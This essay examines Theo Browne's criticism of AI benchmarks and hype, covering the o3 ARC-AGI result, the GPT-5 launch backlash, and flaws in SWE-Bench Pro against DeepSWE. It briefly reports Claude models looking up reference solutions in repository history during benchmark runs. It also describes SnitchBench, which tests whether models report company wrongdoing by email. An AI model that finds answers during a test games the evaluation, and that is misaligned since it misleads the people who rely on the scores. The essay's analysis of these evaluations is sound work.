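# Theo Browne on AI hype, benchmarks and claims of AGI

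## Theo Browne, the o3 result and talk of AGI

Theo Browne, known online as Theo or t3.gg, is a software developer, company founder and YouTuber who reviews AI models for programmers. He often argues that test scores and AI labs' marketing overstate what a new model can do in real work, though he has also strongly praised several models. He came to AI from web development. In his essay *I'm So Happy I Quit My Dream Job*, he recalls working at Twitch, the livestreaming site, on a team that built the technology behind its marathon broadcasts. He founded Ping Labs in September 2021 and took it through the start-up programme Y Combinator the following winter. According to AI Engineer's *Theo Browne*, a conference biography, the company's first product helped livestreamers collaborate through their broadcasting software, and he started making videos partly to understand the people he was selling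 to. Stackforce's *Theo Browne*, which appears to reproduce his own profile text, dates the YouTube channel to April 2022 and gives it three million views a month. GraphQL's *Theo Browne* suggests that his interests as a speaker were still full-stack web development and the programming language TypeScript as late as 2023.

Browne now makes money from AI as well as commenting on it. His company runs T3 Chat, which gives users one interface to models from several laboratories, and makes T3 Code, a tool for working with coding agents (models that read, edit and run code over many steps to finish a task). He also sells a course on AI and invests in startups. TBPN Digest's *Theo Browne on Ping Labs, building creator tools after Twitch* (2025), an interview summary, puts the number at over 100 Y Combinator companies, while the Stackforce profile gives "over 50 startups", possibly because he never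 updated it. These interests matter when he judges models, though they do not all favour the same verdict. A company that resells access to models gains when people are excited about AI, but it loses when a laboratory raises its prices, and it competes with that laboratory's own chat product. In his March 2025 video *I can't believe this is real*, Browne criticised OpenAI for its price on a model called o1-pro. The video's description thanks a sponsor, then sends viewers who would rather not pay $600 to T3 Chat. The complaint may have been fair, but it also served as an advertisement for his own product.

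### The o3 result

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. OpenAI's announcement of its model o3 on 20 December 2024 is a good example of how much can depend on one. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) picked out a puzzle that o3 failed even with a very large budget. The solver had to draw a line between single blue squares and turn any rectangle the line crossed blue.

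ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran the tests itself and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It used 400 public puzzles and 100 "semi-private" ones, which it keeps off the internet to check whether a model is overfitted to puzzles it has seen. At OpenAI's direction, it tested o3 with 6 samples per puzzle and again with 1,024, which took roughly 172 times the compute. On the semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples, within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5% that same year.

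| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens used | Cost per puzzle now listed | Price per million tokens this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 | about $80 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | about $80 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 | about $600 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 | about $80 |

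The jump from 5% is hard to interpret. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set, a separate pool of practice puzzles. The rules allow this, and it differs from contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's own tasks or answers in a model's training data. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the practice, so it could not tell how much of the score came from it. The model also scored higher on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones, by seven points at the cheap setting and four at the expensive one. Either some contamination or a slightly easier public set would produce that pattern.

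Comparing o3 with GPT-4o also makes o3 look more impressive. Programs that simply try out large numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% on the benchmark years earlier, and by December 2024 a large ensemble of low-compute entries from a public competition could score 81% on another private set of puzzles. It would be odd to call that ensemble generally intelligent. The o3 result was surprising because it came from a descendant of the GPT models, which had improved only from 0% to 5% in four years.

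### What the score cost

Willison started from the first price ARC Prize published, $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles at the cheap setting, or about $17 each. OpenAI had not disclosed a price for the expensive setting, so he multiplied by 172, the ratio of compute between the two settings. That gave $1,148,444, or nearly $2,900 a puzzle, assuming cost rises in proportion to compute.

He offered this as a ballpark figure, and it is probably about double the actual cost for the public puzzles. Laboratories bill by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. The expensive run on the public set used about 86 times as many tokens as the cheap one. At the original price, which comes to roughly $60 per million tokens, the expensive run would have cost about $570,000, or a little over $1,400 a puzzle.

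ARC Prize has since repriced the runs twice. In March 2025 it switched to o1-pro's price, which Browne had attacked in his video three days earlier, and in December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's, $80 per million tokens. It seems not to have updated one row of its table the second time. The $167 listed for a public puzzle still reflects the o1-pro price, and at o3-pro's price it would be about $22. The listed cost of the same run therefore rose from $17 a puzzle to $167. At the o1-pro price, the run that qualified for the leaderboard would have cost around $20,000, double the limit.

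These figures are retail prices that ARC Prize borrowed from other models because the tested o3 never had a price of its own, so they don't show what OpenAI spent. The ratio between the two settings is more reliable. On the semi-private puzzles, the higher-compute setting used about 170 times as many tokens as the lower one and scored twelve percentage points higher. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle to solve the same kind of task.

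### A breakthrough, and why Chollet did not call it AGI

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and wrote its analysis, called the result a genuine breakthrough. He bases this on his view of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. The model retrieves the program that best fits a prompt and runs it. He thinks such a system can become very good at any task for which it has enough training data, but cannot build a new program for a task unlike anything in the store. ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be tasks of this unfamiliar kind.

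Chollet guessed that o3 did build new programs. He thought it searched through many possible chains of thought, the written steps a model takes towards an answer, and presumably used a second model to judge which were promising. Such a search would follow many dead ends, which would explain why one puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens. He said he was speculating, since OpenAI had not published the design. He also saw limits in the design. The "programs" were sentences rather than code, so the system could not run them on the puzzle to check whether they worked, and a model acting as judge might make mistakes on unfamiliar problems. He also believed that o3 depended on reasoning examples that human experts had written and labelled.

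AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do, but definitions differ. Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By this standard o3 fell short, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also expected it to do badly on the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, where early data suggested it would score under 30% even with heavy compute, while a smart person with no training would score over 95%.

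By late 2026 models had largely solved both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so the particular gap that Chollet pointed to in 2024 has mostly closed, and quickly. Whether this brings AGI nearer depends on the definition. Under Chollet's, beating any one benchmark is only weak evidence of AGI, because puzzle-makers can always look for new puzzles that models fail. ARC Prize had begun work on a third version before it launched the second. His standard is therefore hard to game, but it has no pass mark and is only loosely connected to work. A model might do most office jobs well and still fail a child's puzzle with no commercial value. Someone who defines AGI by work would call that model AGI, but Chollet would not.

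Another caveat probably mattered more to programmers at the time. When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that this was not the version that had taken the test. Developers who started using o3 that spring had no reason to assume it would score 75.7%, let alone 87.5%.

### Where Browne comes in

No first-hand record of Browne's reaction to o3 has turned up, nor has any dated statement by him on AGI or on laboratory executives' talk of it. His general complaint is that scores and marketing oversell models. Applied to a case like o3, that could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

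He might mean that a score is wrong, perhaps because the answers leaked into the training data or because the verifier, the program that decides whether an answer is correct, made mistakes. Anyone can check this by going through the answers or running the model on fresh tasks. The claim looks weak against the o3 result, since ARC Prize did the testing and held back the puzzles behind the headline figure.

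Browne might instead accept the score but deny that it carries over to daily work. This objection to o3 is much stronger. The version released to the public differed from the one tested, the best result took a budget that no working programmer would spend on a small task, and recolouring grids is very different from maintaining a code base. Settling this objection would require measuring the work itself, since checking the answers again would not help.

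The remaining possibility is that "AGI" is too vague to test, so no score could confirm or refute an executive's claim that it is close. The disagreement between Chollet's definition and the work-based one lends this some support. But this objection is to the word, and a person could hold it while believing every published number and finding the models extremely useful.

Browne's comments on AI in 2026 mostly concern daily work. In May he responded to ThePrimeagen, a programmer and streamer who is sceptical of coding agents. According to YouTube Summaries' *Prime is right about AI* (2026), a short machine-made summary of the video, he conceded that careless AI-written code is a growing burden on reviewers, and that juniors who let an agent do everything stop building intuition. He still held that experienced engineers can get more done with agents, and blamed bad process for much of the trouble.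 The summary also reports that he rejects the idea that AI replaces junior engineers, arguing that the market now collapsing is for writing boilerplate, the routine code that programs need in quantity. His argument bears on predictions about jobs, some of which come from laboratory executives, but the summary does not connect it with those predictions or with AGI.

Browne took back an earlier position in a talk he gave in the summer of 2026 at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for people who build software with AI. In *Everything we knew about software has changed*, Browne (2026) said, "I was wrong when I claimed that we were hitting a wall before," and added that he was now confident the models would keep getting better. He did not say which earlier claim he meant or when he had made it, so readers can't judge from the talk how far off he had been. A claim about a wall is a forecast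 of how fast models will improve, and someone could get that badly wrong and still be right that a particular benchmark score had overstated what a model could do.

In the same talk, Browne said that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, could trivially handle most of the tickets (small assigned tasks) he used to close at his previous job, so the newer and stronger Claude Mythos would not improve that work. He told the audience that the new model will not feel very different if they give it an old prompt. If he is right, everyday tasks can become too easy to show further progress, as ARC-AGI-1 did. A programmer who tries a new model on last year's tickets may notice no improvement because the tickets are too easy, even if the model is better. The same applies to reviewers, including Browne, so "it made no difference to my work" is weaker evidence of hype than it sounds.

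The support for this is one experienced user's impression. AI Engineer's *Everything we knew about software has changed* (2026), an edited write-up of the talk, notes that his ranking of the models is based on his own experience with them, not on comparative benchmark results. He also had a commercial interest in his advice, which was to attempt much bigger projects than used to make sense for a small team. His main example was a full-stack cloud platform, a service for hosting complete web applications with their databases and logins. He was building one himself, called Lakebed, and told the audience it was coming soon. He did limit his claim, saying that a small team could add a database platform to its product in a day or two, but not one as reliable as Amazon's.

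## The launch of GPT-5 and his revised verdict

About two weeks before it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI brought five developers to its headquarters to try the model while a professional crew filmed them. Willison (2025), one of the five, named the others as Browne, Claire Vo, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang (swyx). Willison had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a release for the footage, and the other four presumably did too.

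Willison also disclosed that the couple of hours he spent on this were "paid time". His sentence is about the whole group, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI paid everyone. He refers readers to his own disclosures for the details and does not say what the others received. No statement by Browne about payment for the event has turned up, so his terms are unknown. He did appear in OpenAI's launch publicity, which benefits a YouTuber even without a fee.

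GPT-5 came out on 7 August, and Browne praised it. *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, published the following week on the personal blog Birchtree, sums up his reaction as "He loved it" but does not quote him. Swyx, who co-hosts the newsletter and podcast Latent Space, recalled in its article *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* that Browne "did the Hexagon ball thing" on camera. In this popular demonstration, the model writes a program that shows a ball bouncing inside a spinning hexagon. Anyone can see whether the ball moves plausibly, but the test usually takes a single prompt and starts from an empty file, whereas most programming work means changing existing code. Browne may have tried harder tests off camera.

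### The backlash

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". *GPT‑5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that within days, developers were complaining of worse performance and other users were mourning older models they had treated as friends or therapists. Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had removed eight of those older models from ChatGPT without advance notice. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

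The name raised expectations too. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump, while GPT-5 was "not noticeably better" than GPT-4. The blogger Zvi disagreed in *GPT-5*, arguing that the model was a modest step up from o3 but a very large one from the original GPT-4, and that OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names. If he is right, a user could be disappointed by GPT-5 even though it was the best model available.

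Browne had appeared in OpenAI's film and praised the product, and according to Birchtree, people called him a shill. He responded with a follow-up video, which Birchtree describes as an apology that "isn't really an apology", because Browne's defence was that the GPT-5 on sale was not the one he had tested. On this account, he withdrew his praise for the released product but stood by what he had seen in the preview. In September, Swyx also wrote that Browne had "changed tune post release".

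### Was it the same model?

Browne's defence is plausible, since AI laboratories often adjust a model in the last weeks before launch. But OpenAI had confirmed that the released version of o3 differed from the tested one, and no such confirmation has turned up for GPT-5.

The best evidence comes from the other people at the event. Hylak came close to supporting Browne. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he called ChatGPT "really bad right now" and said he had "no idea how they let it happen". But he also said that GPT-5 behaved differently in ChatGPT and in the API, which other companies' programs use to call the model. He still thought GPT-5 was fantastic with the right software around it, and he recommended trying it in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. This suggests that much of the problem was how ChatGPT served the model, and that the model itself had not become much worse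 since the preview.

Swyx also reported no decline. At the event he had given GPT-5 a bug in his own code that he had failed to fix in dozens of hours of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5 added logging to the program, had him read the logs back to it, and found the solution. He blamed the bad first reactions on people who had not used the model for anything real. He was hardly neutral, since he had appeared in the same film and his article introduced an interview with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. His test was still closer to a programmer's daily work than the bouncing-ball test was.

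"Not the same GPT-5" could also mean that OpenAI changed the trained model, lowered the default amount of reasoning, or put different software around it. A tester would notice a difference in each case, but only the first is a changed model. Browne could have narrowed this down by rerunning his preview prompts through the API, several times each and at a stated reasoning setting, then publishing both sets of results. Without such a comparison, his explanation is possible but unproven.

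### The router

The evidence for a fault in ChatGPT is much better. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models, some quick and cheap, others slower and better at hard problems. A program called a router chose which one answered each message. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had presented it as a fix for the old menu of models, which he called "a very confusing mess".

On 8 August Altman admitted that the router had not been working for part of launch day. He wrote in an update, reproduced by Willison (2025), that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. He promised that GPT-5 would seem smarter from then on, and that OpenAI would adjust how the router chose between models and show users which one had answered. The next day OpenAI put the stronger versions in ChatGPT's main menu.

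Even a working router could leave people with very different impressions of GPT-5. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access, found that it classified one of his problems as easy about two thirds of the time. He said, in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), that someone asking "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, perhaps within one conversation. He cited rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that placed GPT-5 first at its high reasoning setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal one. A reviewer using the high setting and a customer stuck with the minimal one could therefore disagree about GPT-5 even if both described it accurately.

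The router can't fully explain the mixed reactions, because many programmers never used it. Users of Cursor, a code editor that calls models through the API, were also divided. One started a thread on the company's forum, *GPT 5 is really bad (at least in Cursor)*, to complain that the model was painfully slow and ignored instructions. The user said that when asked for a simple change to one file, it had added duplicate calls to the server "just in case". In Zvi's collection, one programmer found coding with GPT-5 through the API "like a lottery", but several others preferred it to Claude.

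Some of this disagreement probably comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and runs its steps. Hylak complained that companies had only replaced the name of a Claude model with "gpt-5" in their products, and said more changes were needed. One user in Cursor's *GPT-5 Main Discussion Thread* reported that the model was noticeably better than the day before, especially in large codebases, but was not sure whether Cursor had changed something internally. Others disliked waiting. One person in Zvi's collection went back to Cursor's automatic model selection, which he said gave 80% of the quality in a quarter of the time. A two-hour session at OpenAI's offices might not show how annoying that delay becomes over a week.

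### Early access and enthusiasm

Birchtree's explanation was that taking part in the launch had probably coloured Browne's judgement, even if he sincerely believed it hadn't. The author admits to the same weakness, having been far more excited while recording a podcast in a special room at a conference than he would have been on an ordinary call. The post also argues that nobody should make extremely confident statements about a new model in the first few days, because people repeatedly declare a new leader, find its faults, and calm down.

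No direct reply from Browne to the post has turned up. According to Birchtree, Browne had already denied in the follow-up video that being at OpenAI affected his opinion. The post also says he seemed to have concluded that being genuine was not worth the abuse. It calls this the wrong lesson and recommends staying genuine but being slower to say anything definitive.

Most of the other people with early access were also enthusiastic, though to different degrees, as would be expected if early access reliably produced praise. Besides Mollick, they included the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer.

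| Early tester | A task they tried | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Browne | Ball bouncing in a spinning hexagon | Loved it, then revised his verdict |
| Willison | Drawing a pelican on a bicycle | "My new favorite model", but no dramatic departure |
| Swyx | A bug that he had been stuck on for months | Very impressed |
| Hylak | Writing | Fantastic in the right software, really bad in ChatGPT |
| Mollick | A business plan and a 3D city builder | "A very big deal", with an unreliable router |
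| Cowen | Questions about economics and history | "A big fan" |
| Shumer | His day-to-day work | "Quite let down" at first |

These opinions are more favourable than the public's, but we can't tell how much of the difference is due to access. OpenAI chose whom to invite, and may have chosen people who like new models. The testers were also experienced, and more likely than the average ChatGPT user to know which version to use and what to ask it. The programmer Taelin, who was not at the filmed event, reached a similar conclusion after GPT-5 solved debugging problems that no earlier model had. He called it "a leap" and said he had held back at first because he did not want to post too fast and regret it again.

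Shumer's case counts against the idea that early access alone makes people enthusiastic. He received GPT-5 on 21 July and at first thought it felt like "GPT-4.2 at best". Willison had the model for about two weeks and gave a favourable but measured verdict. Early access can also make a review more reliable by giving the reviewer time to get past the first impression. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* repeated its writer's view that release day is the worst day to review a model, because there is too much the reviewer doesn't yet know.

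The choice of task may have mattered as much as the invitation. After the filming, Swyx was convinced that developers needed better informal tests, because simple one-prompt requests no longer showed what a coding agent could do. A harsher commenter in Zvi's collection claimed that OpenAI had overtrained the strongest versions on one-shot tests "that get the YouTubers impressed". The commenter gave no evidence, but laboratories know which demonstrations are popular, and it is easy to train a model for one like the bouncing ball.

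The router and the reasoning settings probably account for much of the gap between Browne's first verdict and what ChatGPT users experienced, while harnesses and slow responses explain more of the complaints from programmers. The novelty and excitement of the launch are a good explanation for his confidence, but a weaker one for why he liked the model at all. Zvi, who thought OpenAI had botched the launch, still judged the thinking and pro versions to be the best of their kind. Browne's first verdict may therefore have been closer to the truth about the model than the backlash suggested, though it was a poor guide to what ChatGPT users would get that week.

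### How he has used early access since

A month later Browne reviewed GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 built for OpenAI's coding tools. According to Willison, Browne was generally impressed but found the model surprisingly bad at using Codex CLI's search tool to navigate code. That criticism was more useful to programmers than a general verdict because it identified a specific fault, which OpenAI might be able to fix without retraining the model.

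OpenAI also gave him early access to GPT-5.6 in July 2026. By his account, the company asked only that he delay formal content about the model and set no limits on what he could say. Such delays are ordinary in product reviewing, and these terms would have let him publish a hostile review. Even under such terms, a reviewer who makes a living from being early has a reason to stay on good terms with the laboratory. OpenAI did, however, keep giving him access after he complained about the released GPT-5 in a public video.

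His review of GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, shows a bigger change. It was a feedback letter he had sent to OpenAI before the release. In the part Willison quotes, Browne says the model manages its subagents, the helper agents it gives parts of a job to, "pretty well", but complains that it interrupts long tasks to ask about internal details the user could not possibly understand. Two hours after he told it to make a new level for the video game Outer Wilds, it stopped to ask him which of two video files one of its own reviewers should write to.

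Browne wrote this criticism before the public could try the model, so he was not following a backlash. The task was also far closer than the hexagon to the work people now give coding agents, and it revealed a fault that a one-prompt demonstration could not have shown. His testing seems to have improved, at least in these examples, although part of the change may reflect better models, since few reviewers in August 2025 would have left an agent alone for two hours to build part of a game.

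Browne still bases some of his opinions on versions that the public cannot yet use. If OpenAI changes a model between preview and release, a careful letter about the preview can go out of date, as his praise for GPT-5 did, unless he repeats the same tasks on the released version.

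## Coding benchmarks and the tests he prefers

On 31 May 2026 Browne published a video called "AI code benchmarks lied to us", which mainly criticized SWE-Bench Pro, then a standard test for coding agents. According to *OpenAI crushed Anthropic on a benchmark that actually matches reality*, a machine-generated summary of the video, he argued that the scores had become meaningless. They put models such as GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash close to OpenAI's best, and he thought nobody believed the models were that close. He preferred a new benchmark called DeepSWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 28%.

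The summary describes Browne as "an investor in Data Curve", the start-up that makes DeepSWE. He may have said so in the video, but no transcript has turned up to confirm it. Sacra's *Datacurve*, a company profile, does not name him among the backers, though such profiles often leave out small investors. Datacurve sells coding data that AI laboratories use to train and test models. Competition between laboratories on DeepSWE probably helps Datacurve sell data, so an investor has a reason to promote the benchmark. Outsiders have since checked much of what he said.

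### What is wrong with SWE-Bench Pro

Open-source programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Each task in the SWE-bench family of benchmarks starts with the code as it was before a merged pull request, and an agent must make the change again. A verifier then runs tests that came with the original change. *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper on the benchmark of the same name, describes precautions against contamination and bad tasks: the benchmark's makers used code whose licences restrict commercial training, added proprietary code, and had a professional engineer review every problem.

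Despite these precautions, the test environment included each project's full edit history, which contained the original solution. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the answer in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed, which accounted for about 25% and 18% of their passes, respectively. Gemini models did this about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Browne treats this as contamination, but it is a separate fault, since the model finds the answer during the test and need not have seen it in training. The leak also can't explain why weak models looked strong, because Anthropic's best models gained the most from it.

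The evidence of contamination in the stricter sense is weaker. *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters*, an independent analysis of DeepSWE, cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2 could reproduce an original solution word for word from a one-sentence description. But OpenAI reported this in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which is about an older benchmark and recommends SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks also come from code on the internet, so models have probably memorised some of them too.

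Browne's complaint about the prompts is partly right. SWE-Bench Pro's prompts include an instruction that agents "should not modify the testing logic or any of the tests". On DeepSWE, which has no such instruction, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in over 80% of runs, compared with 28% and 18% respectively on SWE-Bench Pro. The instruction apparently discouraged a habit that helps programmers catch their own mistakes. According to the summary, Browne also argued that Opus benefited from ignoring the instruction. This argument is less convincing, because adding a new test does not clearly break a rule against modifying existing ones, and GPT-5.4 sometimes added tests too.

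The verifiers are a bigger problem. In one task, the original programmer had moved some code into a small private function. An agent put the same logic directly where the program needed it, which worked equally well. But the agent failed because the tests tried to load the private function by name, which wasn't in the prompt.

### How much bad grading hides

To estimate how often this happens, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether the answers were right. VentureBeat and *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* report that SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers accepted 8.5% of wrong answers and rejected 24% of right ones.

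Two models that truly solve 70% and 50% of the tasks would score about 55.8% and 42.3%, shrinking a 20-point gap to 13.5 points. The better model would get credit for 76% of its right answers, worth 53.2 points, and for 8.5% of its wrong ones, worth 2.6.

These definitions are probably wrong, though. VentureBeat also says that the verifiers erred in about a third of all trials, but if 8.5% and 24% were the error rates for wrong and right answers, the overall rate would have to lie between them. The two figures add up to 32.5%, so they are almost certainly shares of all trials, which makes the grading much worse. If 60% of the answers in the sample were truly right, the verifiers rejected 24 of every 60 right answers, or 40%, and accepted 8.5 of every 40 wrong ones, or about 21%.

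| Benchmark and reading of the error rates | Score of a model that solves 70% | Score of a model that solves 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, as the press described them | 55.8% | 42.3% | 13.5 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, as shares of all trials | 48.4% | 40.6% | 7.8 points |
| DeepSWE, as the press described them | 69.3% | 49.6% | 19.7 points |

The 60% is an assumption, but any other value would leave a gap of eight points or less on the second reading. DeepSWE's reported rates of 0.3% and 1.1% are so low that the choice of definition hardly matters.

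The example also assumes that the verifiers make the same mistakes for every model, which is doubtful. A model that remembers the original solution will tend to use the names the tests require. It could pass where a better programmer with a fresh solution fails, and the benchmark would then rank them in the wrong order. Something like this may have happened, because a verifier that rejects at least 24% of right answers should limit even a perfect model to 76%, yet GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. The models may have had information that wasn't in the prompts, or the 30 sampled tasks may have been unusually bad, or the judge may have been too generous.

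Nobody has independently calibrated that judge, as *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* points out. The published notes to a Datacurve talk, Shi (2026), *DeepSWE*, likewise say that the company's later technical report measures disagreement between the verifier and the judge rather than a true error rate.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* is therefore important support for Browne. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had AI agents investigate these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same flagged tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Some tests required details that the prompt had left out, and others passed incomplete work. Some prompts omitted requirements or pointed models towards the wrong behaviour.

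OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The real share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed. OpenAI counted tasks while Datacurve counted trials, so the similar percentages don't exactly confirm each other. But Browne's central complaint about the grading no longer depends on evidence from a company he is said to have invested in. The makers of SWE-Bench Pro seem to have responded too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, a paper from November 2026, cites a second version described as "cleaner" and "harder-to-game".

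### What DeepSWE measures

DeepSWE has 113 newly written tasks from 91 open-source projects in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Go and Rust. Shi said the task authors are often maintainers or core contributors of the projects. The prompts average 2,158 characters, compared with 4,614 in SWE-Bench Pro, but the reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code, compared with 120. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes one task in which the agent must extend a small programming language so that users can take every second or third item from a list. The verifiers check what the finished program does, so the agent can structure the code in any way that works.

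The next table combines SWE-Bench Pro scores from *When the Ruler Is Wrong, No Measurement Matters* with results from Datacurve's *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents* and its June revision, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026).

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE v1 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 70% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 56% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 54% | – |
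| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 32% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 28% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.2% | 8% | – |

The order of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 means little, because each score had a margin of error of five points. The larger gaps are real differences on these tasks, but a wide spread does not prove that a benchmark is accurate. Longer tasks spread models out even when the grading is perfect. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a ten-step task about 60% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 35% of the time. Contamination may have contributed to Claude Haiku 4.5's drop from 39% on SWE-Bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE, but the extra difficulty could also explain it.

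Outside checks have found faults in DeepSWE, though smaller ones. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of the 113 reference solutions through its own verifier. All of them failed at first because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software, and four still failed after Kim fixed that. The cause could have been bad tasks, unreliable tests, or changes in software the tasks depend on. Even if no model could pass those four, the highest possible score would be above 96%. Datacurve's June revision removed some unreliable tests and moved grading to a separate, clean environment. The order at the top stayed the same, but Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nine points on the same tasks, so small differences on the leaderboard deserve little weight.

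Another difficulty is that DeepSWE runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that lets models work only through typed commands. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models with different editing tools, so the common harness might hold some models back more than others. According to the summary, Browne claimed that Opus did about 10% worse in Anthropic's own Claude Code, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 40% to 20% in Google's tool. He suspected that Claude Code's built-in instructions hold the model back. These figures probably come from Datacurve's harness comparison, which Kim notes used ten tasks with one run each. If so, the evidence is weak, because the Opus result would be a difference of one task and the Gemini result a difference of two.

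Browne mentioned several of DeepSWE's limits himself, including its lack of C++ and Java and its shortage of bug-finding and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). A more basic limit is that its verifiers accept any code that behaves correctly, so they can't measure whether the code is well written. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified tasks and could ask for changes over poor code quality even when the code worked.

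DeepSWE is also getting easier for new models. In November 2026, LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* listed Meta's Muse Wonder Full first with 79.0%, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 78.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%, all in tests their makers ran. In May Browne had said that no open-weight model reached half the best score. By November Meituan had reported 64.6% for its open-weight model LongCat-2.5. Part of the gain is surely real progress, but Datacurve put the tasks and solutions online in May, so they may be in the training data of any model trained since then.

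### His own tests

Browne has also made small benchmarks. In SkateBench, a model is given a description of the movements in a skateboard trick and has to name the trick. Around the start of 2026, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was first on the leaderboard, and the older o3-pro ranked above GPT-5.2 Pro. Few laboratories would bother to train a model for this task, and the answers are easy to grade. The test probably measures some mixture of spatial reasoning and knowledge of skateboarding. A surprising result can show that a newer model is not better at everything, but it is very little help to a programmer choosing a model for work.

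SnitchBench, from 2025, tests whether a model will report serious wrongdoing at a company to the authorities or the press. It gives the model evidence of the wrongdoing and tools such as email. A high score is not clearly good or bad, and the result may depend heavily on the model's instructions about how to act. Still, a company that plans to give an agent access to its email would want to know how the agent would behave in this situation, which coding benchmarks don't measure.

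His advice to programmers is more useful than either test. The summary says he recommends logging every failure, with the model, the prompt, the tools and the exact version of the code, then trying the same tasks on new models. The collection stays private and matches the owner's work, but it makes every new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each have an 80% chance of solving any task in a programmer's work, and the programmer logs only the first model's failures. The first model scores zero on the logged tasks and the second solves about 80% of them, so the second looks far better although the two are equally good. Logging some successes too, and rerunning both models on every logged task, would fix this.

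### When a ranking looks wrong

Browne began to distrust SWE-Bench Pro because of a ranking that contradicted his experience. He had earlier applied the same check to a speed test of web frameworks, which are toolkits for building websites. According to TwinMind's *We need to talk about this benchmark*, another machine-made summary, React produced pages about 14 times as fast as Next.js in the test. Browne noticed that the test also ranked Solid behind React, although Solid is usually faster.

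He then looked for the cause and found that the React version was doing less work, because it did not produce a valid web page and left out the code that makes a page interactive. When he added a tenth of a second to each request, about what a real site might spend on fetching data, the gap fell to 1.5 times, and with several requests at once it fell to 1.28 times. This showed that the difference would rarely matter on a real site, though not that Next.js was quick at building pages. The odd ranking had given him a reason to inspect the test, and the problems he found justified rejecting it.

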